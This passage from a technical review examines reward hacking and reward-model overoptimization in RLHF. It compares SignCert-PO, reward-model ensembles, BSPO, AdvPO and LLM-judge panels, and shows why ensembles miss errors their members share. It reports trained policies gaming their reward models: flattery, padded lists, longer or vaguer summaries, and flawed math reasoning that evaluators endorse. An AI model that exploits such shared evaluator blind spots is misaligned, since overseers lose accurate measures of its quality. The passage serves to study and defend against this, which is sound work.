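A's advantage depends entirely on a feature that the reward model weights heavily, so it keeps most of its effect. B also scores above average, but it differs from the other responses mainly in a feature that the reward model gives no weight. A small weight on that feature could cancel B's advantage, and training now slightly discourages B. If B is really a good response, this is a mistake that training with the unprotected reward model would have avoided.

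The reversal can be abrupt when two responses are nearly tied. For example, if both have ‖h − h̄‖ = 2 and their advantages are 0.01 and −0.01, their weighted advantages are −0.39 and 0.39. Training then strongly discourages the response with the slightly higher score and encourages the other. Setting negative weights to zero would avoid this by ignoring such responses, but Ono and colleagues choose not to, arguing that some plausible reward model would reverse the sign.

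They also reset δ in each batch so that a chosen share of responses has a Δ below it. If that share is 40%, training reverses the advantages of 40% of the responses, whether the reward model is poor or nearly perfect. Training the reward model on more data may change which responses are affected but not how many. A developer who installs a better reward model has to lower the share by hand.

The derivation considers errors only in the last layer, because finding Δ for the whole reward model required too much memory. To test this shortcut, Ono and colleagues added random changes to all the parameters of one reward model. Responses with a larger Δ kept their sign more often (rank correlation 0.72), and their signs agreed more often with the gold reward model's. These results support using Δ as a warning, but they do not show how large δ should be.

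### Comparing requirements

Ono and colleagues timed several of these methods on eight GPUs with a 1-billion-parameter policy. One training step took about 7.5 seconds with either SignCert-PO or a version of GRPO with no added robustness method. BSPO took 9.9 seconds and AdvPO took 10.9. An ensemble of three reward models also took 7.5 seconds, but only because its members were smaller, to keep the total size comparable.

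For a downloaded reward model whose training data is unavailable, the practical choices are the KL penalty, early stopping, caution and SignCert-PO. A developer who trains the reward model can use any of the methods. One advantage of an ensemble is that its penalty shrinks as its members come to agree. However, the members can agree and still be wrong if they share the same error.

| Method | Information used | Extra computation | Needs the reward model's training data? | Relaxes by itself as uncertainty falls? |
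|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Probabilities under the policy and reference policy | One pass through the reference policy | No | No |
| Early stopping | Quality at saved checkpoints | Labeling or judging at each checkpoint | No | Only if the developer measures quality again for each reward model |
| BSPO | Which tokens fit the reward model's data | About 25–30% more time per step | Yes | Only if new data covers more kinds of text |
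| Ensemble mean | Average of several scores | Several reward models | Yes, to train the members | It has no penalty to relax |
| Ensemble minimum, variance penalty or entropic score | Disagreement among several scores | Several reward models | Yes, to train the members | Yes, as the members agree more |
| Minimum over DPO policies | Disagreement among several policies | Several policies and repeated sampling | It uses the preference data directly | Yes, as the policies agree more |
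| Reward-Robust RLHF | The most certain head and the worst case | Several heads on one reward model | Yes, to train the heads | Yes, as the heads agree more |
| AdvPO | Features of the policy's responses and of the training data | About 45–55% more time per step | Yes | Yes, as data accumulates in the direction of the policy's drift |
| Caution | Error in predicting the reward model's features | A small predictor and two more passes per response | No, only prompts and sampled responses | No, because it measures unfamiliarity |
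| SignCert-PO | Last-layer weights and features of the sampled responses | Almost none | No | No, because it reverses a fixed share of advantages |

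## Checking for errors that the method cannot detect

An ensemble protects against an overrated response only if its members score it differently. Suppose a user asks who the South African president is, and the policy replies with warm praise for the question and the wrong name. The reply deserves −1, but five reward models that have all learned to reward flattery score it 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. Pessimism barely lowers the score because the models share the same error. The mean is 2.0, the minimum is 1.9, and the variance penalty from Section 4 with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.0025. A penalty ten times stronger would subtract 0.025.

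### Shared and individual error

We can split each member's error on a response into a shared part, which is the same for every member, and an individual part, which differs from member to member. If the two parts are independent and the ensemble has J members, then

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance / J

Adding members to an ensemble of reward models reduces only the part of the error that differs between members. Disagreement, the variance of the members' scores for one response, also measures only that part, because a shared error moves all the scores by the same amount.

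Suppose the errors of five reward models in an ensemble have a shared variance of 0.9 and an individual variance of 0.1 on flattering responses, and a shared variance of 0.1 and an individual variance of 0.9 on technical ones. The average score then has an error variance of 0.92 on flattering responses and 0.28 on technical ones. But the variance between the models' scores is nine times higher on technical responses, so a variance penalty would mostly lower the scores of the responses that the ensemble scores more accurately.

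If all members have the same total error variance, the correlation ρ between two members' errors is the share of that variance that is shared. The average of J members is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective ensemble size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | 5 members | 20 members | 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 4.81 | 5 |
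| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reward models do not quite amount to two independent ones.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

A developer might hope to estimate the shared error by analyzing the scores more cleverly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that this is impossible without outside evidence or further assumptions. The proof is short. Apart from a constant for each prompt, a member's score is the response's true quality plus the member's error. Choose any shift for each response, so long as the shifts average zero over the responses to the prompt. Add the shift to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

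(quality + shift) + (error − shift) = quality + error

The scores stay exactly the same, and so does anything calculated from them, including disagreement.

For example, suppose all five members score a flattering answer 2 and a plain answer 1, and the policy gives each answer half the time. The scores might be correct, or the flattering answer might deserve 0 and the plain one 3, which would make every member's score 2 too high for the first and 2 too low for the second. Adding members or samples cannot distinguish these cases. To do that, we must either assume something about the errors or measure quality independently of the ensemble. CARE, a method for combining judges' scores, takes the first approach by modeling the factors that mislead several judges at once.

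### How much shared error costs

Shared error matters in best-of-N only if it changes which response wins. The winner's average score is at least as high as that of the truly best response in the sample, so the quality lost is at most the winner's error minus the best response's error. That difference cannot be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the N errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average loss is therefore at most

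2 × √(2V log N)

where V is the variance of the average error. With five members, a correlation of 0.5 and a total error variance of 1 per member, V is 0.6 and the bound is 3.65 at N = 16. Increasing N to 1,000 raises the bound by 58%, while adding unlimited members with the same correlation lowers it by only 9%.

In simulations with normal errors, the actual loss never exceeded 12% of this bound, so the bound is better for comparing ensembles than for predicting results. The bound also assumes that the errors still average zero on whatever responses the search produces. Policy training can break that assumption by moving toward responses that all ensemble members overrate.

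*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also reports audits of real reward models. One audit combined two DeBERTa models, a Gemma model and a Mistral model, and used a Llama-based reward model to measure quality. The four counted as 1.56 independent models on one small policy's responses and 1.49 on another's. At N = 32, the score overstated the chosen response's quality by 1.19 with one DeBERTa model and 0.80 with the ensemble for the first policy, and by 1.27 and 0.69 for the second. The loss in quality relative to the best available response fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble can therefore reduce how much scores overstate quality without choosing much better responses. But this audit tested only a few combinations, so the particular models used may explain part of the difference.

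A second audit tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on grade-school math problems, where the correct answers are known. Choosing the response with the highest average score across all five models, out of 32 responses, gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems. That was 2.8 percentage points higher than a single model achieved on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement gave 10.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the plain average. At least one of the 32 responses was correct for about 37% of the problems, so every rule missed most of the correct answers it could have chosen. The policy solved only 3% of problems per attempt, which limits how far these results generalize.

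### Eisenstein and colleagues' study

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence that reward models in an ensemble share errors that training can exploit. They used human preference data for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in dialogue. In a third task, summarizing news, the reward model scored only whether the source article supported the summary.

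To find out where diversity comes from, they trained T5 language models from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they fine-tuned every model into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They built pretraining-seed ensembles from five reward models with different pretraining runs, and fine-tuning-seed ensembles from five that shared the same run.

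The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. On the dialogue task, the largest ones averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But the models often scored different responses highest. In best-of-16 on Reddit summaries, two large reward models from the same pretraining run scored the same summary highest 57% of the time, and two from different runs only 40% of the time.

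Reward models from the same pretraining run also shared some of each other's overestimates. At N = 64, a large reward model gave the summaries it chose an average score of 2.88. Others from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. A fine-tuning-seed ensemble would therefore have missed about half of the overestimate that the different runs exposed. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues' split-data experiment, described in Section 1, used two reward models with the same pretraining and so may have understated reward hacking.

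Both kinds of ensemble improved best-of-N. The win rate is how often a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, scored the selected response above an ordinary one. With large reward models and mean scores, the win rate on Reddit summaries at N = 64 was 90.0% for the pretraining-seed ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. On dialogue at N = 32, the win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. The scoring rule made little difference, and the mean usually did about as well as any other. With the large pretraining-seed ensemble, using the minimum score gave a win rate of 88.3% on Reddit summaries, slightly lower than using the mean. More cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest reward models on that task.

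For RLHF, they trained policies with several values of the KL coefficient. The next table gives the dialogue results at β = 0.025, one of the weaker penalties. The last three columns show the average score from the larger reward model, and the ensembles again use the mean.

| Reward model size | Accuracy | Single reward model | Fine-tuning-seed ensemble | Pretraining-seed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
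| 220 million | 66.7% | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 770 million | 68.5% | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 3 billion | 69.2% | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |

The benefit of the pretraining-seed ensemble fell from 1.57 with the smallest reward models to 0.23 with the largest. At β = 0.3, where the KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, an ensemble made almost no difference at any reward model size. The benefit doesn't always shrink as reward models grow. In best-of-N on Reddit summaries, the gain was no smaller for large reward models than for small ones. The evaluator was only 71.5% accurate on dialogue comparisons, barely better than the largest reward models it was used to judge.

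Overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with pretraining-seed ensembles, but it still occurred with those ensembles. On Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from β = 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the pretraining-seed ensemble's result from −0.34 to −0.82. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they replaced the T5 evaluator with PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, apparently because the T5 evaluator shared some of the reward models' errors.

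They then looked for changes in the trained policies' responses and found five that the whole pretraining-seed ensemble encouraged:

- In dialogue, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, whether preferred or rejected.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that Reddit summaries copied from the original post also doubled.
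- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers, which made them less specific and so harder to contradict.

The news task gained least from ensembles, and the kind of ensemble hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy, writing less. More generally, they argue that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. The preference for length described in Section 1 is an example, because all the ensemble members extrapolated it in the same way.

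### What later studies found

Reward models from different developers might share fewer errors than reward models that differ only in their random seed. Most of the newer evidence comes from language models prompted to act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Because their errors were correlated, the nine were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these questions are ambiguous, but the effective number of judges was no higher on RewardBench, where judges compare pairs of responses, at 1.99.

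The average error correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and only slightly lower, 0.39, between families. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. Kohli found that established methods for weighting votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

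*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling products for online shops, found a larger benefit from mixing model families. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. The panel also outperformed every individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. A panel equivalent to only a few independent judges can still be useful, but unanimous agreement among its members is weak evidence that they are right.

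More accurate judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares small open models with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 RewardBench pairs, the three frontier models were 92% accurate on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, so they counted as only 1.41 independent judges. Five small models, with an average accuracy of 66%, counted as 2.77. Accuracy still mattered much more than independence here, since the frontier models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the small models. On pairs testing safety, where the frontier models were only 71% accurate on average, their majority vote did no better than the small models'.

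A low correlation can also mislead developers who monitor nothing else, because the correlation can fall while the panel becomes less accurate. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure in one group of judges by reversing the correct labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already supported the response marked as worse. When they did this to 20% of the pairs, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the share of strong majorities that were right fell to 79%.

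These studies measure judges on fixed sets of questions, but training can push a policy toward the errors that the judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against several evaluators at once. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy on grade-school math problems improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

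### One outside check or two

A developer can check the ensemble against a stronger judge, but the judge's own errors distort the measurement. Suppose the developer estimates the ensemble's error by subtracting the judge's score from the ensemble's average. If the judge's errors are independent of the ensemble's and have variance τ², the estimated error variance is too high by τ². Each judge error shifts every member's measured error by the same amount and leaves the disagreement between members unchanged, so it looks like an error that the whole ensemble shares.

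If the judge has the same bias as the ensemble, the measurement instead understates the ensemble's error. Both scores are inflated, so subtracting one from the other cancels the error they share. Section 1 described the same risk for gold reward models.

Two independent checks can remove the first distortion. The developer measures the ensemble's error on each response against each check, centers both sets of measurements, multiplies the two values for each response, and averages the products. The checks' errors cancel on average because they are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's errors, leaving the variance of the ensemble's average error. In a simulation where this variance was 0.625 and each check had an error variance of 1, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports estimates of 1.63 with one check and 0.62 with two.

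Two reward models from different families may not meet this condition. In the same paper, a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model served as checks. On math problems with at least one correct response, they ranked a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time, not far above the 62% for the ensemble they were meant to check. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must have measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts. A program that verifies answers and a person who reads them are more likely to make unrelated mistakes.

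Even good checks need many labels to guarantee that the remaining error is small. The paper derives such a guarantee from two checks, but with 80 pairs of responses it was too loose to be informative in any of the 855 cases tested. A useful guarantee would have needed around 100,000 pairs. A developer with a few hundred labels can find serious shared errors but cannot rule out rare ones.

OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o shows how several checks can miss the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 25, 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Offline tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported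 that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results and started withdrawing it three days later.

User trials at OpenAI measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If users rate agreeable answers highly, both the reward and the trial will favor flattery, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are good. The account doesn't describe an ensemble of reward models, so it illustrates how checks can share an error but doesn't test pessimism.

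### Comparing disagreement with fresh labels

A developer can test whether disagreement identifies the errors that matter by labeling the responses that the ensemble scores highest:

1. Take a late checkpoint from the pilot run in Section 2. For each of 400 prompts, sample 16 responses and keep the one with the highest ensemble score.
2. Pair it with a response to the same prompt from the reference policy, so that a flaw that now affects all of the trained policy's responses can still show up.
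3. Calculate how much higher each member scores the first response than the second. Put the members' gaps on a common scale, then use their standard deviation across members as the measure of disagreement. Using gaps removes any constant that a member adds to all responses to a prompt.
4. Have people choose the better response without seeing the scores, or use a program where it can verify the answers. Count an error whenever the ensemble's preference is wrong.
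5. Divide the pairs into those with high and low disagreement, using a cutoff chosen on other data, and calculate the error rate in each group.
6. Repeat the procedure with the reference policy's own highest-scored responses to see what error rate was normal before training.

The two groups can then have high or low error rates, which gives four combinations:

| Disagreement | Error | Likely explanation | Response |
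|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The members agree and are right | Little protection is necessary |
| High | Low | Individual errors cancel in the average | Use the mean, because pessimism would penalize good responses |
| High | High | Some members overrate responses that others score correctly | Try pessimism |
| Low | High | The members share an error | Correct the reward models or their data, because a stronger disagreement penalty will not help |

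Suppose the labels show errors in 30% of 200 high-disagreement pairs and 20% of 200 low-disagreement pairs. The difference is about 2.3 times its standard error, so disagreement probably helps predict errors. But even if pessimism replaced every high-disagreement response with a low-disagreement one, the error rate would fall only from 25% to about 20%. If the two groups had the same error rate, a penalty on disagreement would remove good responses at the same rate as bad ones.

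The low-disagreement errors are worth reading individually because they show what the ensemble members have in common. Once the developer suspects a feature, such as length, list formatting or copied text, they can track it during training without collecting more labels. If the feature becomes far more common than it was among the preferred responses in the training data, the developer has reason to collect labels on responses that have it.

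Other robustness methods need the same test, with their own warning signs in place of disagreement. The warning sign for caution is the predictor's error, and for SignCert-PO it is the size of the change that would reverse the sign of a response's advantage.

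## Setting the strength and testing whether the method helps

A penalty that improves results with one reward model can make them worse with a better one. In Section 3's example, scores had an error variance of 0.25 for familiar responses and 4 for unfamiliar ones. Expected quality in that example is the score divided by one plus the error variance, so it is right to prefer a familiar response that scores 2, with an expected quality of 1.6, to an unfamiliar one that scores 3, with an expected quality of only 0.6.

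Suppose the developer retrains the reward model on more responses like the unfamiliar one, and the error variance falls from 4 to 0.4. If the score is still 3, the unfamiliar response has an expected quality of 2.14 and is the better choice. A penalty still set for the old variance would lead to choosing the familiar response, whose expected quality is 0.54 lower.

The average effect over many pairs is smaller. The next table shows the average quality of the chosen response when every pair contains one familiar and one unfamiliar response. The familiar response's error variance stays at 0.25.

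| Error variance of the unfamiliar response | Choosing the higher raw score | Discount set for the current variance | Discount set for a variance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The right discount adds 0.08 with the poor reward model but less than 0.001 with the improved one. With the improved model, the old discount subtracts 0.06. The old discount becomes harmful once the variance falls below about 1.3, well before the reward model is equally reliable on both kinds of response.

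Section 4's comparison shows which penalties relax by themselves as the reward model improves. The developer has to weaken the others by hand.

### Gains with different models

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with AdvPO, BSPO and an ensemble that penalizes disagreement. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and to follow general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. A gold reward model supplied the preference labels, and the reward model trained on those labels was the same size as the policy. The win rate is how often the gold reward model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response from the dataset.

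The next table shows how many percentage points each method added to the win rate of unprotected training, calculated from the published figures. "Unprotected" training used a KL penalty but no other robustness method.

| Task and policy | Unprotected win rate | SignCert-PO | AdvPO | BSPO | Ensemble with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | +39.0 | +26.0 | +19.4 | −14.9 |
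| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9 | −0.9 | −8.8 | +11.4 | −7.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | +8.4 | +5.5 | −13.6 | −25.5 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 89.9 | +1.3 | +0.1 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9 | +21.7 | +9.1 | +4.4 | +11.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 42.3 | +8.5 | +6.3 | +1.5 | +4.6 |

SignCert-PO helped most where unprotected training did badly. Over three runs, its gain was about 12 times its standard error with Pythia 1B but only 1.9 times with Pythia 2.8B, and the two Qwen differences on summaries were too small to distinguish from zero. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than unprotected training with every policy, and BSPO did worse with both of the larger ones.

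On the instruction task, unprotected training lowered the smaller Qwen policy's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9% and the larger one's from 47.9% to 42.3%. Avoiding that decline accounted for about half of SignCert-PO's gain with the smaller policy and two thirds with the larger one.

The ensemble's poor results on summaries are also visible in the text. In one example, a 17-year-old asks how to turn down a girl after giving her the impression that he wanted to date her. The policy trained with SignCert-PO produced a choppy but usable summary. The one trained with the ensemble wrote a few words about not knowing how to let her down, then repeated "help" over and over.

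### What else differed between the models

The table is consistent with the idea that better reward models need less protection, but other differences between the rows could produce a similar pattern. For example, a policy that already wins 89.9% of comparisons can gain at most 10.1 points, however much protection its reward model needs.

Ono and colleagues also used different judges for the two groups of policies on summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. For the Pythia 1B policies, SignCert-PO's gain was 39.0 points with the reward model as judge, 49.9 with GPT-4.1 Nano and 30.4 with Gemma-3-27B. All three judges preferred SignCert-PO, but the size of the gain depends so much on the judge that comparing the small and large policies is risky.

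The Pythia policies also trained longer than the Qwen policies (2,000 steps versus 500), so they had more time to overoptimize.

The ensemble had three reward models, each smaller than the single model the ensemble replaced. Ono and colleagues tested whether the smaller size explained the ensemble's failure by training three full-sized reward models for Pythia 1B. The win rate was 5.9%, compared with 6.1% for the smaller models, so size was not the problem in that case. However, many of the figures for the competing methods come from a single run, including all those for BSPO and the ensemble with the larger policies.

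Even with a small reward model, protection sometimes has little room to improve results. In a test with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model, unprotected training reached a win rate of 87.3%, and SignCert-PO added only 1.7 points, again in a single run.

Finally, Ono and colleagues chose each method's strength by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, as judged by the gold reward model. Practitioners have no gold reward model, so they would have to find the right strength with far fewer and noisier judgments. The table shows roughly what each method can do when the right strength is already known.

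### Gains with more preference data

Varying the amount of reward model training data while keeping the policy the same gives a cleaner test. Ono and colleagues did this on summaries with the two smaller policies, using datasets that ranged from 116,000 pairs, one for each prompt, to 2.3 million. For each dataset size, they retuned the KL coefficient and tried SignCert-PO with shares of reversed advantages from 10% to 50%.

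The next table gives the results in whole percentage points. Accuracy is the reward model's on-policy accuracy, averaged over the whole of unprotected training.

| Policy | Preference pairs | Accuracy | Unprotected win rate | Gain at the best share | Gain at a 40% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 116,000 | 53% | 21 | +39 | +39 |
| Pythia 1B | 580,000 | 58% | 63 | +5 | +3 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.2 million | 57% | 55 | +23 | +23 |
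| Pythia 1B | 2.3 million | 60% | 64 | −8 | −21 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 116,000 | 66% | 67 | −1 | −7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 580,000 | 67% | 95 | +1 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.2 million | 68% | 94 | +1 | −4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.3 million | 70% | 95 | +2 | +2 |

The gain was largest with the least data, but it did not shrink steadily as data increased. It tracked reward model accuracy more closely. The three large gains came from the three reward models with accuracy below 59%, and the least accurate gained most. Above that level, even the best share changed the win rate by between −8 and +2 points.

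This is the most direct evidence that the benefit shrinks as the reward model improves, but low accuracy and a large gain could both result from the unprotected policy collapsing. A collapse lowers the reward model's accuracy and leaves a lot of room for improvement. Accuracy measured before training might therefore predict the gain less well. Also, every row except the two with 116,000 pairs comes from a single run, which may explain the jump from +23 to −8.

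With Pythia 1B and 2.3 million pairs, SignCert-PO did worse than unprotected training at every share Ono and colleagues tried. This contradicts their conclusion that the method does no harm when the reward model is already reliable. They suggest that reward models trained on more than a million pairs overfit, but unprotected training had its best Pythia result with 2.3 million pairs, so overfitting cannot fully explain the harm.

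The last column shows how much excess pessimism can lower the win rate. A 40% share was best for the weakest reward model, but a developer who kept that share after collecting 20 times as much data would have had a win rate of 43%, compared with 64% with protection turned off.

### Why higher accuracy can mean too much protection

During training of Pythia 1B without a robustness method, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs fell toward 50% as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With SignCert-PO, it stayed at around 60%. The reward model for Pythia 2.8B started out about as accurate but lost accuracy more slowly, which may be why SignCert-PO helped less there.

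Accuracy, which the pilot run already measures, is a poor basis for choosing the strength, because a method can keep it high by preventing the policy from learning anything new. For Qwen 1.5B with 116,000 pairs, a 50% share raised average accuracy from 66% to 72%, while the win rate fell from 67% to 54%. The Pythia run with the highest accuracy (69%, with 2.3 million pairs and a 40% share) had the lowest win rate of all the runs with the same data.

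On-policy accuracy is still useful for comparing reward models on the same set of responses, but comparing protection strengths requires labels that show which policy's responses are better.

### Simpler ways to get most of the gain

The 39-point gain with Pythia 1B was measured at the end of training, after the unprotected policy had deteriorated. That policy's win rate had peaked at 55.8%, and stopping there would have achieved 34.8 of the 39 points, although finding the right moment would have required the gold reward model. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%, so it was still somewhat better and did not depend on stopping at the right time.

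Keeping the reward model up to date had a similar effect. Ono and colleagues retrained it during policy training to keep it accurate on the policy's current responses. Retraining alone raised the win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%. Adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%, a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 39 points without retraining. The runs with retraining used a single seed, but their results fit the prediction that robustness methods help less when the reward model is better.

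A simpler version of SignCert-PO uses only the size of each advantage, not the features. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage in a batch, so responses close to average lose most of their influence or have the sign of their advantage reversed. This version reached 54.3%, which accounts for 33 points of the 39-point gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from shrinking or reversing small advantages, and the rest came from accounting for unusual features.

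SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. At β = 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At β = 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate and gold score than training without it. Raising β without SignCert-PO kept the policy closer to the reference policy, but the gold score never peaked as high as it did with SignCert-PO. A developer tuning SignCert-PO should therefore start with a KL penalty that prevents collapse, then test whether adding SignCert-PO improves on the penalty alone.

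### How much weight to give the worst case

Reward-Robust RLHF has a different setting for its strength, the weight w on the ordinary score, with the remaining weight going to the worst-case score. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 800 steps at each of six values of w, from 0 to 1, and tested the resulting policies on 16 benchmark measures covering skills such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

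The reported average gain over ordinary RLHF rises from 0.99% after 200 steps to 2.42% after 800 steps for w = 0.4, and from 1.40% to 2.03% for w = 0.6. These appear to be relative gains. The following gains at 800 steps are calculated from the scores themselves and averaged over the 15 accuracy measures.

| w | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

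Using the worst case alone (w = 0) did about as well as any mixture, so the results support using some protection but give little reason to prefer w = 0.4 to w = 0. Nearly a third of the gain at w = 0.4 came from grade-school math problems, where ordinary RLHF lowered the score from 33.2% to 31.5% and the protected policy raised it to 36.2%.

Differences this small are hard to distinguish from noise. The starting model was supposed to be the same in the 200-step and 800-step results, but its score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, was 61.7 in the first and 64.9 in the second. That 3.2-point gap is as large as the best protected policy's advantage over ordinary RLHF on the same test.

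The benchmarks are also an odd way to judge training on human preferences, because they measure whether the policy kept or improved its skills, not whether people like its answers better. Ordinary RLHF changed average accuracy by only about 0.2 points from the starting model, so these tests captured little of what the training was meant to achieve. A method that limited how much the policy changed could score well just by preserving skills it already had.

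Yan and colleagues also trained one policy on the highest of the five heads' scores and another on the lowest. The lowest score gave better results on 12 of the 16 measures, the highest on three, and they tied on one. The policy trained on the lowest score improved more slowly at first on some tasks, but more steadily over 1,000 steps. Training on the mean score gave results between the two, and these tended to decline after 800 steps. This supports their argument that overrating responses does more harm than underrating them, at least for a policy that starts out fairly capable.

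Another test replaced the reward model's scores with random numbers for 200 steps. Performance fell most with one random score per response, less with the lowest of several random scores, and least when every response got the same score. This is a weak argument for pessimism, because the policy did best when it had nothing to learn from, and a developer with a random reward model should not be training at all.

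None of these tests varied the quality of the reward model, so they can't show whether the benefit shrinks as the reward model improves. Yan and colleagues expect the quality of the reward model and the training data to matter most for long-term success.

### Ensembles of larger reward models

Coste and colleagues varied the reward model's size and concluded that an ensemble's gains add to those from a larger model. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labeled responses to 46,000 AlpacaFarm prompts.

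Human annotators often disagree in about a quarter of cases, so Coste and colleagues also made a second version of the data in which they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the pairs. The reward models were 60% to 75% accurate on held-out pairs.

The experiments with 44-million-parameter reward models compared ensembles with the average result of using each member alone. In best-of-N with N = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalizing their variance prevented overoptimization in both cases, while averaging the scores still allowed some with noisy labels.

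In PPO, both pessimistic rules needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent overoptimization completely. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times stronger to do the same, and it noticeably reduced the gold score. At every β tested, the pessimistic rules did at least as well as a single reward model.

The next table compares ensembles with single reward models of the same size, used either to select responses or to train the policy. It shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher, so 50% would mean no benefit. All the reward models were trained on the noisy labels.

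| Method | 7 million | 44 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, mean | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% |
| Best-of-N, variance penalty | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, variance penalty | 59.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% |

The benefit did not shrink as the reward models grew, and in best-of-N it was much larger for the largest ones. The PPO column for the 1.3-billion-parameter models is less comparable to the others. Coste and colleagues trained that policy for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 because it learned more slowly, and the extra training made the ensemble's advantage clearer.

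Most of the best-of-N benefit came from averaging rather than pessimism. With the largest reward models, the mean alone won 72.3% of the time, and the variance penalty added only 1.5 percentage points. The penalty mattered more in PPO. With the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the mean won 56.2% of the time and the variance penalty won 63.1%.

### Weighing the conflicting results

Coste and colleagues and Ono and colleagues both found that a penalized ensemble helped on AlpacaFarm instructions. Their conclusions differ because Ono and colleagues' ensemble failed on summaries, which Coste and colleagues did not test. The task alone doesn't explain the failure, since ensembles helped with Reddit summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. Ensemble size may be part of the explanation, because Ono and colleagues used only three members, and Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement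 from three to four but little from four to five.

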